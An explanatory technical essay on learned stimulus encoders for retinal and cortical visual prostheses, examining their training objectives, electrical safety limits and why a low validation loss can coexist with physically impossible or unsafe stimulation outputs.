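# Why validation loss misses unsafe outputs in neural stimulus encoders, and how to test for them

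## Stimulus encoders and how they are trained

A visual prosthesis is an implant that electrically stimulates the retina or visual cortex to give a blind person a crude form of sight. A camera films the scene, and software called a stimulus encoder converts each image into electrical pulses for the implant's electrodes to deliver. Traditional encoders assign stronger currents to brighter parts of the image. Research groups have since built encoders from neural networks, which they train in simulation and select by how closely the predicted percept (what the user would see) matches the image. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested nine such networks for the retina and the cortex. They found that a network can score well on this measure and still specify pulses that are physically impossible or exceed safety limits. This can happen because of what the networks output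 and what the training score measures.

### From camera to phosphene

The Argus II is an implant that rests on the surface of the retina. Its user wears glasses with a small camera, which sends video to a processor on a belt or shoulder strap. The processor converts the image into electronic signals, and a transmitter on the glasses sends these wirelessly to a receiver on the eye. A thin cable connects the receiver to an array of 60 electrodes, in six rows of ten. According to *Reading Visual Braille with a Retinal Prosthesis*, pulses from the electrodes excite retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, and the activity travels along that nerve to the visual cortex. The user then sees a spot of light, called a phosphene.

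A cortical prosthesis bypasses the eye and the optic nerve, so it could help people who have lost either. Its electrodes sit in or near the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring patches of tissue correspond roughly to neighbouring parts of the visual field. An electrode's position therefore largely determines where its phosphene appears. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes the first person to receive one such device, a 57-year-old woman with a 96-electrode array. Eighty-eight of the electrodes produced phosphenes, and after training she could recognise some letters.

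Electrodes in these devices deliver current in short pulses. A biphasic pulse has two phases. Current flows in one direction for a fraction of a millisecond and then in the other, so no net charge stays in the tissue. A series of these pulses is called a biphasic pulse train, and three numbers describe it. Amplitude is the strength of the current, in microamperes (µA). Frequency is the number of pulses per second, in hertz. Pulse duration, in this literature, is the length of one phase, so the whole pulse takes at least twice as long.

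*Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception* tested three Argus II users with 250-millisecond pulse trains and 0.45-millisecond phases. At 20 hertz, such a train would contain five pulses, one every 50 milliseconds, and current would flow for only 0.9 milliseconds of each 50. A stimulus is the full set of these numbers for all electrodes and one image.

### The older encoder and the learned one

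The Argus II processor turns the camera image into what *The Argus-II Retinal Prosthesis Implantation* calls a real-time brightness map. The conventional encoder then sets each electrode's amplitude from the brightness of the matching pixel, so the stimulus is a downsampled copy of the image. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* imitates present-day retinal implants similarly, by averaging the image over a patch about 130 micrometres wide around each electrode and passing the average through an S-shaped curve to get a current.

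*Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses* (Granley, Relic and Beyeler, 2022) calls it a common misconception that each electrode lights up one pixel. A retinal electrode also excites nerve fibres that run past it on their way to the optic nerve, so the user may see a line or a wedge where the designer intended a dot. Two electrodes over the same bundle of fibres may not produce two separate phosphenes. Phosphene shapes also differ a great deal between patients, so a shrunken copy of the image often produces a percept that nobody could recognise.

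Building a learned encoder starts with a forward model, a simulation that predicts what a person would see from a given stimulus. The encoder has to invert this model by finding the stimulus whose predicted percept is closest to a given image. Realistic forward models are too nonlinear to invert algebraically, so researchers train a neural network to approximate the inverse.

Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, state the training objective for the retinal encoder that Downing and colleagues later tested. In slightly simplified notation:

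$$w^{*} \approx \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\phi}\Big[\,d\big(t,\; f(\mathrm{encoder}_{w}(t,\phi);\,\phi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the target image, $w$ is the encoder's adjustable weights, $f$ is the forward model, and $\phi$ is a list of 13 numbers that describe one patient. The function $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over targets and patients. Training adjusts the weights to make the predicted percept resemble the target as closely as possible, on average.

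Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the program draws a batch of target images and random values of $\phi$. The encoder computes a stimulus for each, the forward model turns that stimulus into a predicted percept, and $d$ gives the error. Because $f$ is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each encoder weight would alter the error, and it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The forward model stays fixed.

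The distance function has two parts:

$$d(t,\hat t) = \frac{1}{|t|}\Big(\lVert t-\hat t\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert v(t)-v(\hat t)\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first part compares the target $t$ with the predicted percept $\hat t$ pixel by pixel, where $|t|$ is the number of pixels. The second part, weighted by $\beta = 0.000025$, compares the features ($v$) that VGG19, an existing image-recognition network, extracts from each image. These features capture similarity of shape better than pixels do. Neither part includes a safety limit.

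### What the forward model predicts

The 13 patient parameters fall into a few groups. Three give the position and rotation of the implant, and two locate the optic disc, the point where the nerve fibres leave the eye. Another three set the typical size, elongation and orientation of the patient's phosphenes. The remaining five, $a_0$ to $a_4$, govern how a phosphene changes with the stimulus. For electrode $e$:

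$$\text{brightness} = a_0\,\mathrm{amp}_e^{\,a_1} + a_2\,\mathrm{freq}_e$$

$$\text{size} = \rho\,a_3\,\mathrm{amp}_e \qquad \text{elongation} = \lambda\left(\frac{\mathrm{pdur}_e}{0.45}\right)^{a_4}$$

with $\rho$ and $\lambda$ the patient's average size and elongation. More current makes a phosphene brighter and larger. A higher frequency makes it brighter without enlarging it. Since $a_4$ is negative, longer pulses make it rounder. The model draws each phosphene as a blurred ellipse along the local direction of the nerve fibres and adds all the ellipses together.

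These equations have some support in patient data. Granley and colleagues compared the model with thousands of phosphene drawings and ratings of brightness and size, collected over several years from users of a retinal implant. The model predicted shapes much better than earlier models and roughly matched the best of them on brightness and size. This evidence covers only the kinds of stimuli those patients received. During training, an encoder can produce stimuli well outside that range and learn to exploit the forward model's errors there.

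### Training, validation and test sets

Developers of neural networks divide their examples into three sets. The program adjusts the network's weights using the training set. During development, the developers measure the error on the validation set, which the program does not use to adjust the weights, and choose between versions of the network based on that error. They keep the test set aside until those choices are final, because the chosen version may have done well on the validation set partly by luck.

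A loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. For a stimulus encoder, it is the error between a target image and the predicted percept. The validation loss is the average of this error over the validation set, which contains images not used in training. The forward model predicts the percepts, so the validation loss is calculated without testing the encoder on patients.

De Ruyter van Steveninck, Güçlü and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end optimization of prosthetic vision*, give a typical example of how developers use validation loss. They trained a network five times on images of letters in 38 fonts, starting from different random weights each time, and reported the run with the lowest loss on letters in nine other fonts.

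### The retinal encoder

Granley and colleagues' encoder drives a simulated implant with 225 electrodes in a 15 by 15 grid, spaced 400 micrometres apart. For each image, it outputs an amplitude, a frequency and a pulse duration for every electrode, 675 numbers in all. The network has 45 million weights. It takes in the target image and the 13 patient parameters, computes the amplitudes first, and uses them to compute the frequencies and durations. Once trained, it needs less than 5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for live video.

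The final layer consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(0,x)$, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged. Granley and colleagues wrote that they used ReLUs in the 2022 version of the encoder to keep the outputs from going negative. A negative frequency would be meaningless. However, a ReLU doesn't limit how large an output can be. If the earlier layers produce a value of 10,000, the encoder outputs 10,000, and only the training examples make such an output less likely. The layer also computes each of its 675 outputs without enforcing any rule about how frequency, duration and amplitude must fit together.

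The target images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On test images, the encoder reached a loss of 0.05, compared with 5.68 for the conventional encoder. The targets had a maximum brightness of 2, and on that scale a loss of 0.05 means the predicted percept had a root-mean-square error over pixels of at most about 0.22. Downing and colleagues list the same figure, 0.0500, as this encoder's validation loss.

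The hundredfold gap probably exaggerates the practical difference. Squared error heavily penalises percepts that are too bright, and the conventional encoder's percepts were bright enough that Granley and colleagues had to cap them for display in one comparison. Digit-recognition accuracy is easier to interpret, and the improvement there is also large. A separate network correctly classified 95.6% of the digits from the learned encoder's predicted percepts, against 51% for the conventional encoder.

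Both results assume that the encoder receives the patient's true parameters, which nobody can measure directly in a real patient. With guessed parameters, the loss rose to between 0.25 and 1.1, depending on how the guess was made. Granley and colleagues therefore added a fitting procedure in which the patient repeatedly picks the better of two percepts and an algorithm uses the answers to refine its estimate of $\phi$. Over 100 simulated patients, this brought the average loss down to 0.071. The procedure also worked fairly well when the simulated patients departed from the forward model, for instance when the current needed to produce a phosphene differed from the assumed value by up to 300%, but this test still used a simulation in place of a real patient.

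In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had people make the comparisons. The participants had normal sight and looked at simulated phosphenes on a display, so the study tested human judgement but not electrical stimulation. Five of the six retinal networks that Downing and colleagues tested come from this later work. They share the original's general design but differ in the amount of training data and in how the training or the output layer treats frequency and pulse duration.

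### The cortical encoder

*Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, by van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, describes the second encoder, which Downing and colleagues call C-Viseon. It drives 60 electrodes, a random subset of a 10 by 10 array with 0.4 millimetres between neighbours. Frequency and pulse duration are constants, so the network outputs only 60 amplitudes. Its output space is therefore far smaller than the retinal encoder's, and it cannot output an incompatible frequency and pulse duration.

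The forward model is different too. It first locates each electrode's phosphene in the visual field using a map of the human visual cortex, then estimates how far the current spreads. The diameter of the activated tissue in millimetres is $2\sqrt{I/K}$, where $I$ is the current and $K$ is 675 µA per square millimetre, so 100 µA activates a patch about 0.8 millimetres across. A millimetre of cortex covers a much smaller part of the visual field near the centre of gaze than at the edge, so phosphenes are larger at the edge. A phosphene appears only if the activation passes a threshold, which varies from electrode to electrode, and its brightness levels off as activation increases.

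Training also involves a second network, a decoder, which is not used to train the retinal encoder. The decoder reconstructs the original image from the predicted percept, and the program trains both networks together to make the reconstruction accurate. Granley and colleagues had objected to this arrangement in 2022 because a low reconstruction error may mean either that the encoder is good or that the decoder has learned to correct the encoder's mistakes.

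Earlier work by de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues provides evidence for the second possibility. In two of their five training runs, the network represented a white letter by switching on nearly every electrode except those where the letter was. In the run they selected, almost 96% of the electrodes were active on average. The decoder could read such patterns, although a designer would be unlikely to choose them. Van der Grinten and colleagues use a loss that also compares the phosphenes with the image directly, which should make inverted patterns less attractive. Even so, they describe the letters produced by their 60-electrode encoder as poorly recognisable, and attribute this to the small number of electrodes.

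They also trained two variants of the encoder, because neighbouring electrodes can influence each other in real tissue. One variant adds a penalty to the loss when neighbours are active together. The other keeps the original loss but changes the forward model so that current leaks between active electrodes. Downing and colleagues tested all three encoders, with validation losses of 0.074 for the basic encoder, 0.083 for the penalty variant and 0.088 for the leak variant. A loss is only informative within the cortical or retinal family, because the two families use different forward models, images and distance functions. The higher cortical losses therefore do not show that these encoders are worse than the retinal one, which had a loss of 0.05.

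### How near this is to patients

Visual implants are already on sale. Funk (2026), in *Eye Implant To Restore Sight Goes on Market in European Union*, reports that a retinal chip for people with age-related macular degeneration went on sale in the European Union in July 2026. Learned control of the stimulation is at an earlier stage, and the most advanced test so far involved one person.

The journal *Neuron* published that study in August 2026, with Pehuén Moure, Jacob Granley and Fabrizio Grani as joint first authors. *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain* (Herrick, 2026) describes the experiment. The participant was a 27-year-old man blinded by a brain injury. Surgeons in Elche, Spain, implanted a 96-channel array in his visual cortex for six months. The array could record as well as stimulate, so the researchers could see how the surrounding neurons responded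 to each stimulus.

They used those recordings to train a neural network as a forward model of this one man's cortex. The network took in the stimulation settings and the brain activity just before the pulse, and predicted the activity that would follow. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* explains that the team then picked a desired pattern of activity and searched for stimulation that the model predicted would produce it. When they delivered these stimuli to the participant, the recorded activity came closer to the target than with conventional methods, and the stimuli needed less current.

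The target in this study was a pattern of neural activity, whereas the simulated encoders above aim at an image. The study therefore shows that a learned forward model can guide stimulation in a living brain, but not whether an encoder trained on images would give a blind person a recognisable picture. Herrick also reports that the recorded activity predicted what the man saw, including the shape, size, brightness and colour of the phosphenes, better than the stimulation settings did. The forward models behind the retinal and cortical encoders have no recordings to use, so they must predict the percept from the settings. If the result holds beyond this one participant, a percept that matches the target in simulation may look quite different to the person with the implant.

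## What makes a stimulus impossible or unsafe

Downing and colleagues check every stimulus against four conditions to detect impossible or unsafe outputs. One requires each pulse to be physically possible. The other three are safety limits on charge, total current and the number of electrodes in use. An output that breaks any condition is a violation.

### The four conditions

In the table below, $f_i$ is the frequency at electrode $i$ in hertz, $p_i$ is the length of one phase in milliseconds, and $a_i$ is the amplitude in microamperes. Multiplying milliseconds by microamperes gives charge in nanocoulombs (nC).

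| Condition | Requirement | Applies to | Retinal limit | Cortical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse timing | $2p_i - 1000/f_i \le 0$ | each electrode | set by the frequency | always met |
| Charge | $p_i a_i \le \varepsilon_1$ | each electrode | 628 nC (0.628 µC) | 20.4 nC |
| Total current | $\sum_i a_i \le \varepsilon_2$ | whole array | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes | number with $a_i > 0$ is at most $\varepsilon_3$ | whole array | 100 | 30 |

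The 225-electrode retinal encoder therefore requires 452 checks per image: 225 of timing, 225 of charge, one of total current and one of the electrode count.

The timing condition requires each pulse to finish before the next one starts. At 100 hertz, a new pulse starts every 10 milliseconds. If each of a pulse's two phases lasts 6 milliseconds, the pulse takes 12 milliseconds, so no device can deliver the stimulus. Pulses of ordinary length are well within this limit. *A Patient-Specific Computational Framework for the Argus II Implant* used 0.45 milliseconds per phase to mimic daily use of the device, and at that length the condition holds up to about 1,100 hertz.

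An impossible stimulus can still cause harm, because the hardware has to deliver something else or nothing, and the forward model never evaluated that substitute. If a device started the next pulse on time by cutting the second phase short, the two phases would no longer cancel. Qin, Liu and van Gerven (2025), in *Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Charge-Balanced Inputs*, explain that charge left over after each cycle can cause irreversible chemical reactions at the electrode, which damage tissue and corrode the metal. The four conditions assume balanced pulses. The encoder outputs only one amplitude and one phase length per electrode, so the stimulator has to balance the phases.

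The timing formula also leaves out amplitude, so an electrode can violate it even when its current is zero and nothing would reach the tissue.

A stimulus can satisfy the timing condition and still be unsafe. Suppose an electrode delivers 200 µA for 4 milliseconds per phase. The whole pulse takes 8 milliseconds, which fits at any frequency up to 125 hertz, so a stimulator with enough range could produce it. But each phase carries 800 nC, which exceeds the retinal limit of 628 nC. The violation proportion, which is the charge divided by the limit, is 1.27, and any value above 1 is a violation. Long phases are the easiest way to exceed the limit, since a phase of 0.45 milliseconds would need a current of about 1,400 µA to reach it. Training can still favour long phases, because they make phosphenes rounder in the retinal forward model.

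A stimulus can exceed an array-wide limit even when every electrode is within its own limit. If all 225 retinal electrodes deliver 30 µA with 0.45-millisecond phases, each electrode delivers only 13.5 nC per phase, but the currents add up to 6.75 mA, above the 6 mA limit. In the cortex, 40 electrodes at 50 µA would total 2 mA but still exceed the limit of 30 active electrodes.

The two whole-array limits are partly meant to keep the implant working properly. Downing and colleagues justify the current ceiling by the need for stable hardware and the need to avoid unintended current spread, and the limit on electrode count by crosstalk (electrodes interfering with one another) and power consumption. Kasowski, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated prosthetic vision confirms checkerboard as an effective raster pattern*, put more emphasis on injury. They write that regulators limit how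 many electrodes can be active together or in close succession to prevent adverse events, neural damage and electrode wear.

Existing implants stay within such limits by staggering their pulses. The Argus II divides its electrodes into timing groups that fire one after another, and Kasowski and colleagues give 2 to 3 milliseconds as the typical interval between groups in current devices. A 0.9-millisecond pulse ends before the next group starts. The formula for total current adds up every amplitude as if all the electrodes fired at once, which is the worst case, so a stimulus that exceeds 6 mA by this formula might be acceptable on a device that staggers its groups. Staggering would help much less with the 8-millisecond pulse above, which would overlap with the next two or three groups.

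### Where the numbers come from

Downing and colleagues took the retinal charge limit from the Argus II surgeon's manual. They say the manual's figure combines a charge-density threshold from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the size of the device's electrodes. For the other limits, they cite published literature, FDA specifications and advice from clinical experts, but they do not derive each number.

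Two of the conditions match checks in the real device, the Argus II. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit*, written when the agency approved the device in 2013, the processor checks overall current and maximum charge per phase before sending anything to the implant. The retinal limit of 100 active electrodes cannot come from the Argus II, which has only 60 electrodes, 55 of them enabled. The limit presumably reflects a judgement about larger arrays.

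In some patients, the 6 mA ceiling on total current would restrict how many electrodes can be active at once far more than the number of electrodes available. Dividing 6 mA equally among 100 electrodes gives each one 60 µA. *Factors affecting two-point discrimination in Argus II patients* measured the current that three users needed to see a phosphene, and the medians were 210, 274 and 476 µA. At 274 µA per electrode, only 21 electrodes could be active at once within the ceiling.

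The cortical limits come from studies of people with Utah arrays, the type of penetrating electrode array that the cortical encoder simulates. Downing and colleagues describe the values as conservative. The limits also match the settings in a simulation paper by van der Grinten and colleagues, who illustrate their forward model with currents of up to 120 µA at 300 hertz and a pulse width of 170 microseconds. (The caption prints 170 milliseconds, which would fail the timing condition because a new pulse starts every 3.3 milliseconds at 300 hertz.) At 120 µA, a 170-microsecond pulse delivers 20.4 nC, the charge limit, and thirty electrodes together deliver 3.6 mA, the current limit.

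This match suggests that the cortical limits describe the upper end of a customary operating range, because a threshold for tissue damage would be unlikely to fall on exactly these products. The match also makes the limit on total current redundant. If no electrode exceeds 120 µA and no more than 30 are active, the total cannot exceed 3.6 mA. With pulses of that fixed length, a cortical stimulus that breaks the total current limit must therefore also break the charge limit or the limit on active electrodes.

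### Charge and charge density

Downing and colleagues call their second condition a charge density limit, but the formula limits charge. Charge density is charge divided by the electrode's surface area. It matters because a smaller electrode concentrates the same charge on less metal and tissue. A limit in nanocoulombs is therefore valid for only one electrode size.

The Argus II's electrodes are discs 200 micrometres across, with an area of about 0.000314 square centimetres, so 0.628 µC gives a charge density of 2.0 millicoulombs per square centimetre (mC/cm²). This is high by published standards. Another epiretinal implant, with electrodes coated in a form of platinum, has a limit of 0.29 mC/cm² for continuous use and 1 mC/cm² for short tests. Researchers testing a 44-channel implant behind the retina stayed below 0.032 mC/cm². The simulated retinal array's electrodes are 400 micrometres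 apart, centre to centre, and even if they were wide enough to touch, 0.628 µC would give 0.5 mC/cm².

Tests on Argus II users also point to a lower limit. *Efficient Spatial Estimation of Perceptual Thresholds for Retinal Implants* used measurements from four participants in which the current could not exceed 677 µA "due to device safety limits". With 0.45-millisecond phases, that current delivers 305 nC per phase, or 0.97 mC/cm² on a 200-micrometre disc, which is about half the retinal limit in the encoder tests.

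The factor of two may come from adding the charge in both phases of a pulse, whereas the formula $p_i a_i$ counts one phase. A density of 1 mC/cm² on this disc corresponds to 314 nC, and doubling that gives 628 nC. This is a guess, because Downing and colleagues do not show the calculation. If it is right, their test was too lenient by a factor of two. For example, a phase of 200 µA for 2 milliseconds carries 400 nC, which passes their limit but would fail one of 314 nC. The error would lead them to undercount unsafe retinal outputs, so it would not weaken the finding that such outputs exist.

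### The research on tissue damage

Most discussions of safe charge go back to experiments that Douglas McCreery and colleagues published in 1990. They stimulated the cortex of cats continuously for seven hours and then examined the tissue for injured neurons. Their electrodes ranged from fine penetrating tips to much larger discs on the brain's surface. Neither charge density nor charge per phase alone predicted the injuries. A fine tip could operate at a high density without visible damage because it delivered so little charge per phase, while a large disc could cause damage at a much lower density.

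In 1992 Robert Shannon summarised data of this kind in one equation:

$$\log_{10} D = k - \log_{10} Q$$

$Q$ is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, $D$ is the charge density per phase in microcoulombs per square centimetre, and $k$ sets how cautious the limit is. Common choices run from 1.5, which is cautious, to about 1.85, near the edge of the observed damage. The equation says that charge multiplied by density must not exceed $10^k$. Since density is charge divided by area $A$, the largest permitted charge is

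$$Q_{\max} = \sqrt{10^{k} A}$$

An electrode with four times the area can therefore carry only twice the charge, whereas a limit on charge density alone would allow four times as much.

We can compare the limits in the encoder tests by solving the equation for $k$. For the cortical row, we assume an exposed electrode tip of 2,000 square micrometres, a typical size for this kind of array.

| Charge per phase | Electrode | Density | Value of $k$ |
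|---|---|---|---|
| 628 nC (retinal limit in the encoder tests) | 200 µm disc | 2.0 mC/cm² | 3.1 |
| 305 nC (cap in tests of Argus II users) | 200 µm disc | 0.97 mC/cm² | 2.5 |
| 20.4 nC (cortical limit in the encoder tests) | 2,000 µm² tip | 1.0 mC/cm² | 1.3 |

Shannon's equation would allow between 100 and 150 nC for the retinal disc, so the limit in the encoder tests is four to six times higher. This doesn't show that the Argus II injures its users, because the equation describes cat cortex under hours of continuous stimulation, and an electrode array on the retina differs in both arrangement and tissue. The FDA's summary lists retinal damage from excessive stimulation as a potential harm that was not observed in the clinical trial. But Shannon's equation doesn't support the retinal limit, so that limit has to be based on evidence about this device.

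That evidence is better for the electrodes than for the tissue. According to FDA reviewers, the manufacturer ran electrode arrays in saline at the maximum charge density under accelerated ageing. The arrays reached the equivalent of 32 years of use without significant changes in the voltage waveform. Because saline contains no neurons, this test could not detect tissue damage, and most of the animal testing used mechanical models of the implant that delivered no current.

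In the cortex, by contrast, the limit of 20.4 nC satisfies Shannon's equation even at the cautious setting, but the equation is a poor guide for electrodes this small. In a 2016 review, *Tissue damage thresholds during therapeutic electrical stimulation*, Stuart Cogan and colleagues concluded that it does not apply to microelectrodes, and put the damage threshold for them at about 4 nC per phase, roughly a fifth of the cortical limit.

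People with cortical implants have nevertheless received pulses in this range and reported useful phosphenes. The two findings may be compatible, since the animal threshold comes from hours of uninterrupted stimulation and the human studies involve few volunteers. A person can also keep seeing phosphenes while some neurons near an electrode die. The human data make 20.4 nC a reasonable figure for supervised experiments, but they are weaker support for using it in an encoder that would run all day for years.

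### What the limits leave out

A stimulus can satisfy all four conditions and still be harmful, because the limits are incomplete or wrong. Testing against the four conditions cannot reveal this problem, called the limit gap, because the stimulus would pass.

The largest omission is time. Each condition applies to a single stimulus, and frequency enters only through the timing condition. An electrode that delivers 200 µA for 3 milliseconds per phase, or 600 nC, is within the retinal charge limit at every frequency up to 166 hertz. Current flows for 12% of the time at 20 hertz and 96% at 160 hertz, but the charge condition does not distinguish between them. The conditions also don't account for what the electrode delivered a minute or a month earlier. The epiretinal implant has separate limits for short tests and continuous use, and the permitted density differs more than threefold between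 them. The FDA's 2013 summary states that the long-term effects of chronic stimulation are unknown and may include deterioration of the retina or optic nerve.

Phase length may matter for similar reasons. In *Optimization of stimulation parameters for epi-retinal implant based on biosafety consideration*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2020) stimulated retinas from 17 mice with phases of either 1 or 25 milliseconds. Other researchers had proposed the longer phase to make phosphenes sharper. As the amplitude rose, most ganglion cells fired more and then less, and some stopped firing. In retinas with degenerated photoreceptors, the closest match to a patient's, 36% of the cells whose response had declined showed no activity an hour after the short pulses, compared with 62% after the long pulses.

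Lu and colleagues controlled voltage, not current, so the longer pulses probably delivered more charge as well, and a charge limit might have caught some of the damage. Retinal tissue also deteriorates outside the body, although this would affect both groups. The variation between cells is harder to explain by these limitations. Lu and colleagues defined a cell's safety limit as the amplitude at which its firing fell to half its maximum, then looked for the amplitude that activated the most cells without passing their limits. In the degenerated retinas, the best setting activated 78% of cells within their limits with short pulses and 48% with long ones. The rest were either inactive or overstimulated, and a single limit for every electrode hides such differences between cells.

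Electrodes also change over time. If impedance (the opposition of an electrode and the surrounding tissue to current) rises, the stimulator needs a higher voltage to deliver the same pulse. If corrosion or scar tissue blocks half of an electrode's surface, the charge density on the other half doubles, though the calculated charge stays the same. Downing and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations omit impedance, charge-transfer efficiency, heat and the tissue's long-term response, and they propose tests with real hardware as the next step.

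Pulses with the same charge can produce different amounts of heat, so heat needs its own limit. For a fixed resistance, the heat from a pulse is proportional to the square of the current times the pulse's duration. Doubling the current and halving the phase length doubles the heat without changing the charge. In a study on dogs described in the FDA's summary, the surface of the Argus II warmed to no more than 2 °C above body temperature. That result covers the Argus II's electronics and its 55 working electrodes, so a 225-electrode array would need a new test.

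Stimulating the cortex can also cause a seizure. Strong or repeated stimulation can set off abnormal activity that spreads well beyond the electrodes, even when no electrode exceeds a charge limit. The limit on active electrodes may reduce this risk, but it does not depend on how long stimulation lasts, how close together the electrodes are, or whether the person is prone to seizures.

Finally, people differ in what they can tolerate. In *Temporal Properties of Visual Perception on Electrical Stimulation of the Retina*, Pérez Fornos, Sommerhalder and colleagues set the amplitude for each of nine implant users to that person's upper comfortable level. The FDA's summary warns Argus II users against wearing a processor programmed for someone else, because overstimulation could cause discomfort. Downing and colleagues allow for this variation by repeating some of their tests with each limit reduced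 by 10%. But the median current needed to see anything differed more than twofold among the three Argus II users, so a 10% margin probably covers only a small part of the variation. An encoder for a particular patient would need that patient's own limits, measured during fitting and updated as the implant ages.

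## Why a low validation loss does not imply safe outputs

A low validation loss means that an encoder's predicted percepts closely match their targets on average, for images like those it was trained on. The argument against treating this as evidence of safety has five premises, each open to an objection.

### The loss compares percepts, not stimuli

The loss depends on a stimulus only through the percept that the forward model predicts from it, so two stimuli with the same predicted percept get the same loss, even if only one of them is safe.

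Suppose a simplified forward model predicts only brightness, using amplitude and frequency but not pulse duration. An electrode runs at 50 hertz, so a new pulse starts every 20 milliseconds. A pulse with two 0.5-millisecond phases takes 1 millisecond and fits in that interval, but one with two 12-millisecond phases takes 24 milliseconds and does not. The predicted brightness is the same in both cases, so training does not favor the possible pulse over the impossible one.

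Comparing the images in a different way would not make the loss detect unsafe outputs. *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an encoder trained partly with a Dice loss, which measures how well two shapes overlap and gives lit pixels more weight than the black background. This may produce clearer shapes, but the Dice loss still takes only the target and the percept as inputs.

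One objection is that the real retinal forward model does use pulse duration. In the 2023 model by Granley and colleagues, longer pulses make a phosphene rounder without changing its brightness or size. Elongation in this model runs from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a thin streak. For a patient with a typical elongation of 0.9 and an $a_4$ of −0.3, the middle of its range, pulses with 0.5-millisecond phases give an elongation of 0.87, which makes the phosphene about twice as long as it is wide. Pulses with 12-millisecond phases give 0.34, almost a circle.

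The loss can therefore differ between the two pulses, but only because their phosphenes differ in shape. If the target is a round spot, the impossible pulse has the lower loss. Training may then push the encoder towards the impossible pulse, which is worse than if the two losses were equal.

Trained encoders do use duration in this way. Granley and colleagues found that their 2022 encoder used short pulses where the image contained a line along the nerve fibres and long pulses where a line ran across them. On average, it also used more electrodes, higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes than the conventional encoder. The smaller amplitudes help keep the stimulus within the limits on charge and current, but the longer pulses and higher frequencies leave less spare time between pulses, and the extra electrodes bring the stimulus closer to the limit on active electrodes.

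Under the models' equations, some distinct stimuli produce exactly the same percept, even though a retinal stimulus has 675 numbers and a percept has 2,401 pixels, so each stimulus could in principle have its own. Phosphene size is proportional to amplitude, so when an electrode's amplitude is zero, its frequency and duration can take any value without changing the image. In the cortical model, a current too weak to produce a phosphene doesn't change the percept, but its electrode still counts as active. The argument doesn't require exact duplicates, because no encoder reaches a loss of zero, and two slightly different percepts can both have a loss of 0.05.

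### The forward model predicts a percept even for an impossible pulse

The retinal forward model accepts any non-negative amplitude, frequency and duration. It does not check whether a pulse fits in its period, so given a frequency of 50 hertz and a phase of 12 milliseconds, it calculates a brightness and a shape as it would for any other pulse. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights using a prediction about a stimulus that no device could deliver.

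This is an extreme case of a more general problem. Training searches for stimuli whose predicted percepts are close to the target. Some of these stimuli would produce percepts close to the target, while others only appear to because the forward model is wrong about them. The loss is low in both cases, so training can lead the encoder to rely on the model's errors. Granley and colleagues warned in 2023 that unless the forward model is extremely accurate over the whole range of stimuli, the encoder may learn to exploit the model's inaccuracies and produce stimuli that fail in real patients.

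The warning came from an experiment that Granley and colleagues reported in 2022. Some forward models are too slow for training or are not differentiable, so researchers often replace them with a surrogate, a neural network that approximates the forward model. The researchers generated 50,000 random stimuli, calculated their percepts with the true forward model, and trained a separate surrogate for each of four simulated patients. On stimuli held back from training, the surrogates' percepts looked nearly identical to the true ones. The researchers then trained encoders against the surrogates and ran the resulting stimuli through the true forward model.

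The table compares these encoders with the conventional encoder and with one trained on the true model. Recognisability is a digit-recognition network's accuracy on the percepts, as a percentage of its accuracy on the original digits.

| Simulated patient's phosphenes | Surrogate's validation error | Recognisability, conventional encoder | Recognisability, trained on surrogate | Recognisability, trained on true model |
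|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, slightly elongated | 0.0119 | 90.3% | 53.8% | 98.1% |
| Small, very elongated | 0.0189 | 78.1% | 30.7% | 89.3% |
| Large, slightly elongated | 0.0078 | 34.8% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| Large, very elongated | 0.0115 | 28.8% | 18.1% | 94.8% |

A surrogate can be accurate on random stimuli but inaccurate on the stimuli that training selects. For all four patients, encoders trained against the surrogate produced less recognisable digits than the conventional encoder, which needs no training. The most accurate surrogate, with an error of 0.0078, led to one of the worst encoders. Granley and colleagues described the resulting stimuli as almost adversarial, because the surrogate and the true model predicted drastically different percepts for them. The mismatch was largest at extreme settings, such as a very high frequency with a low amplitude.

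The equations of a forward model approximate a patient's retina much as the surrogate approximated the equations, so the same failure could occur in a real patient. But a neural network's errors are irregular, and training may exploit them more easily than the errors of a few smooth equations. Granley and colleagues also suspected that their large range of possible stimuli made the problem worse. If so, the cortical encoder should be less vulnerable, because it sets only 60 amplitudes. The fitted retinal encoder also performed fairly well in the 2023 robustness tests, when the simulated patient differed from the forward model. However, those tests measured percept quality, and the altered forward models had no timing check either, so an impossible pulse could have scored well in every one of them.

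The problem can also occur when the encoder is not a neural network. *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the network with a direct calculation that finds the best stimulus for each image under a simplified, linear forward model. The closest mathematical match to an image can include a negative amplitude, and comparing images does not rule this out, so the designer must add explicit bounds to keep the stimuli feasible and non-negative.

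### An average can hide a rare event

Suppose an encoder has a loss of exactly 0.05 on 9,999 images and a loss of 5, one hundred times as large, on one more. The average is

$$\frac{9{,}999 \times 0.05 + 5}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0505$$

A developer probably wouldn't notice this change. Granley and colleagues report a loss of 0.05 for their encoder, with a standard error of 0.001 across simulated patients, so one disastrous image would change the loss by about half a standard error.

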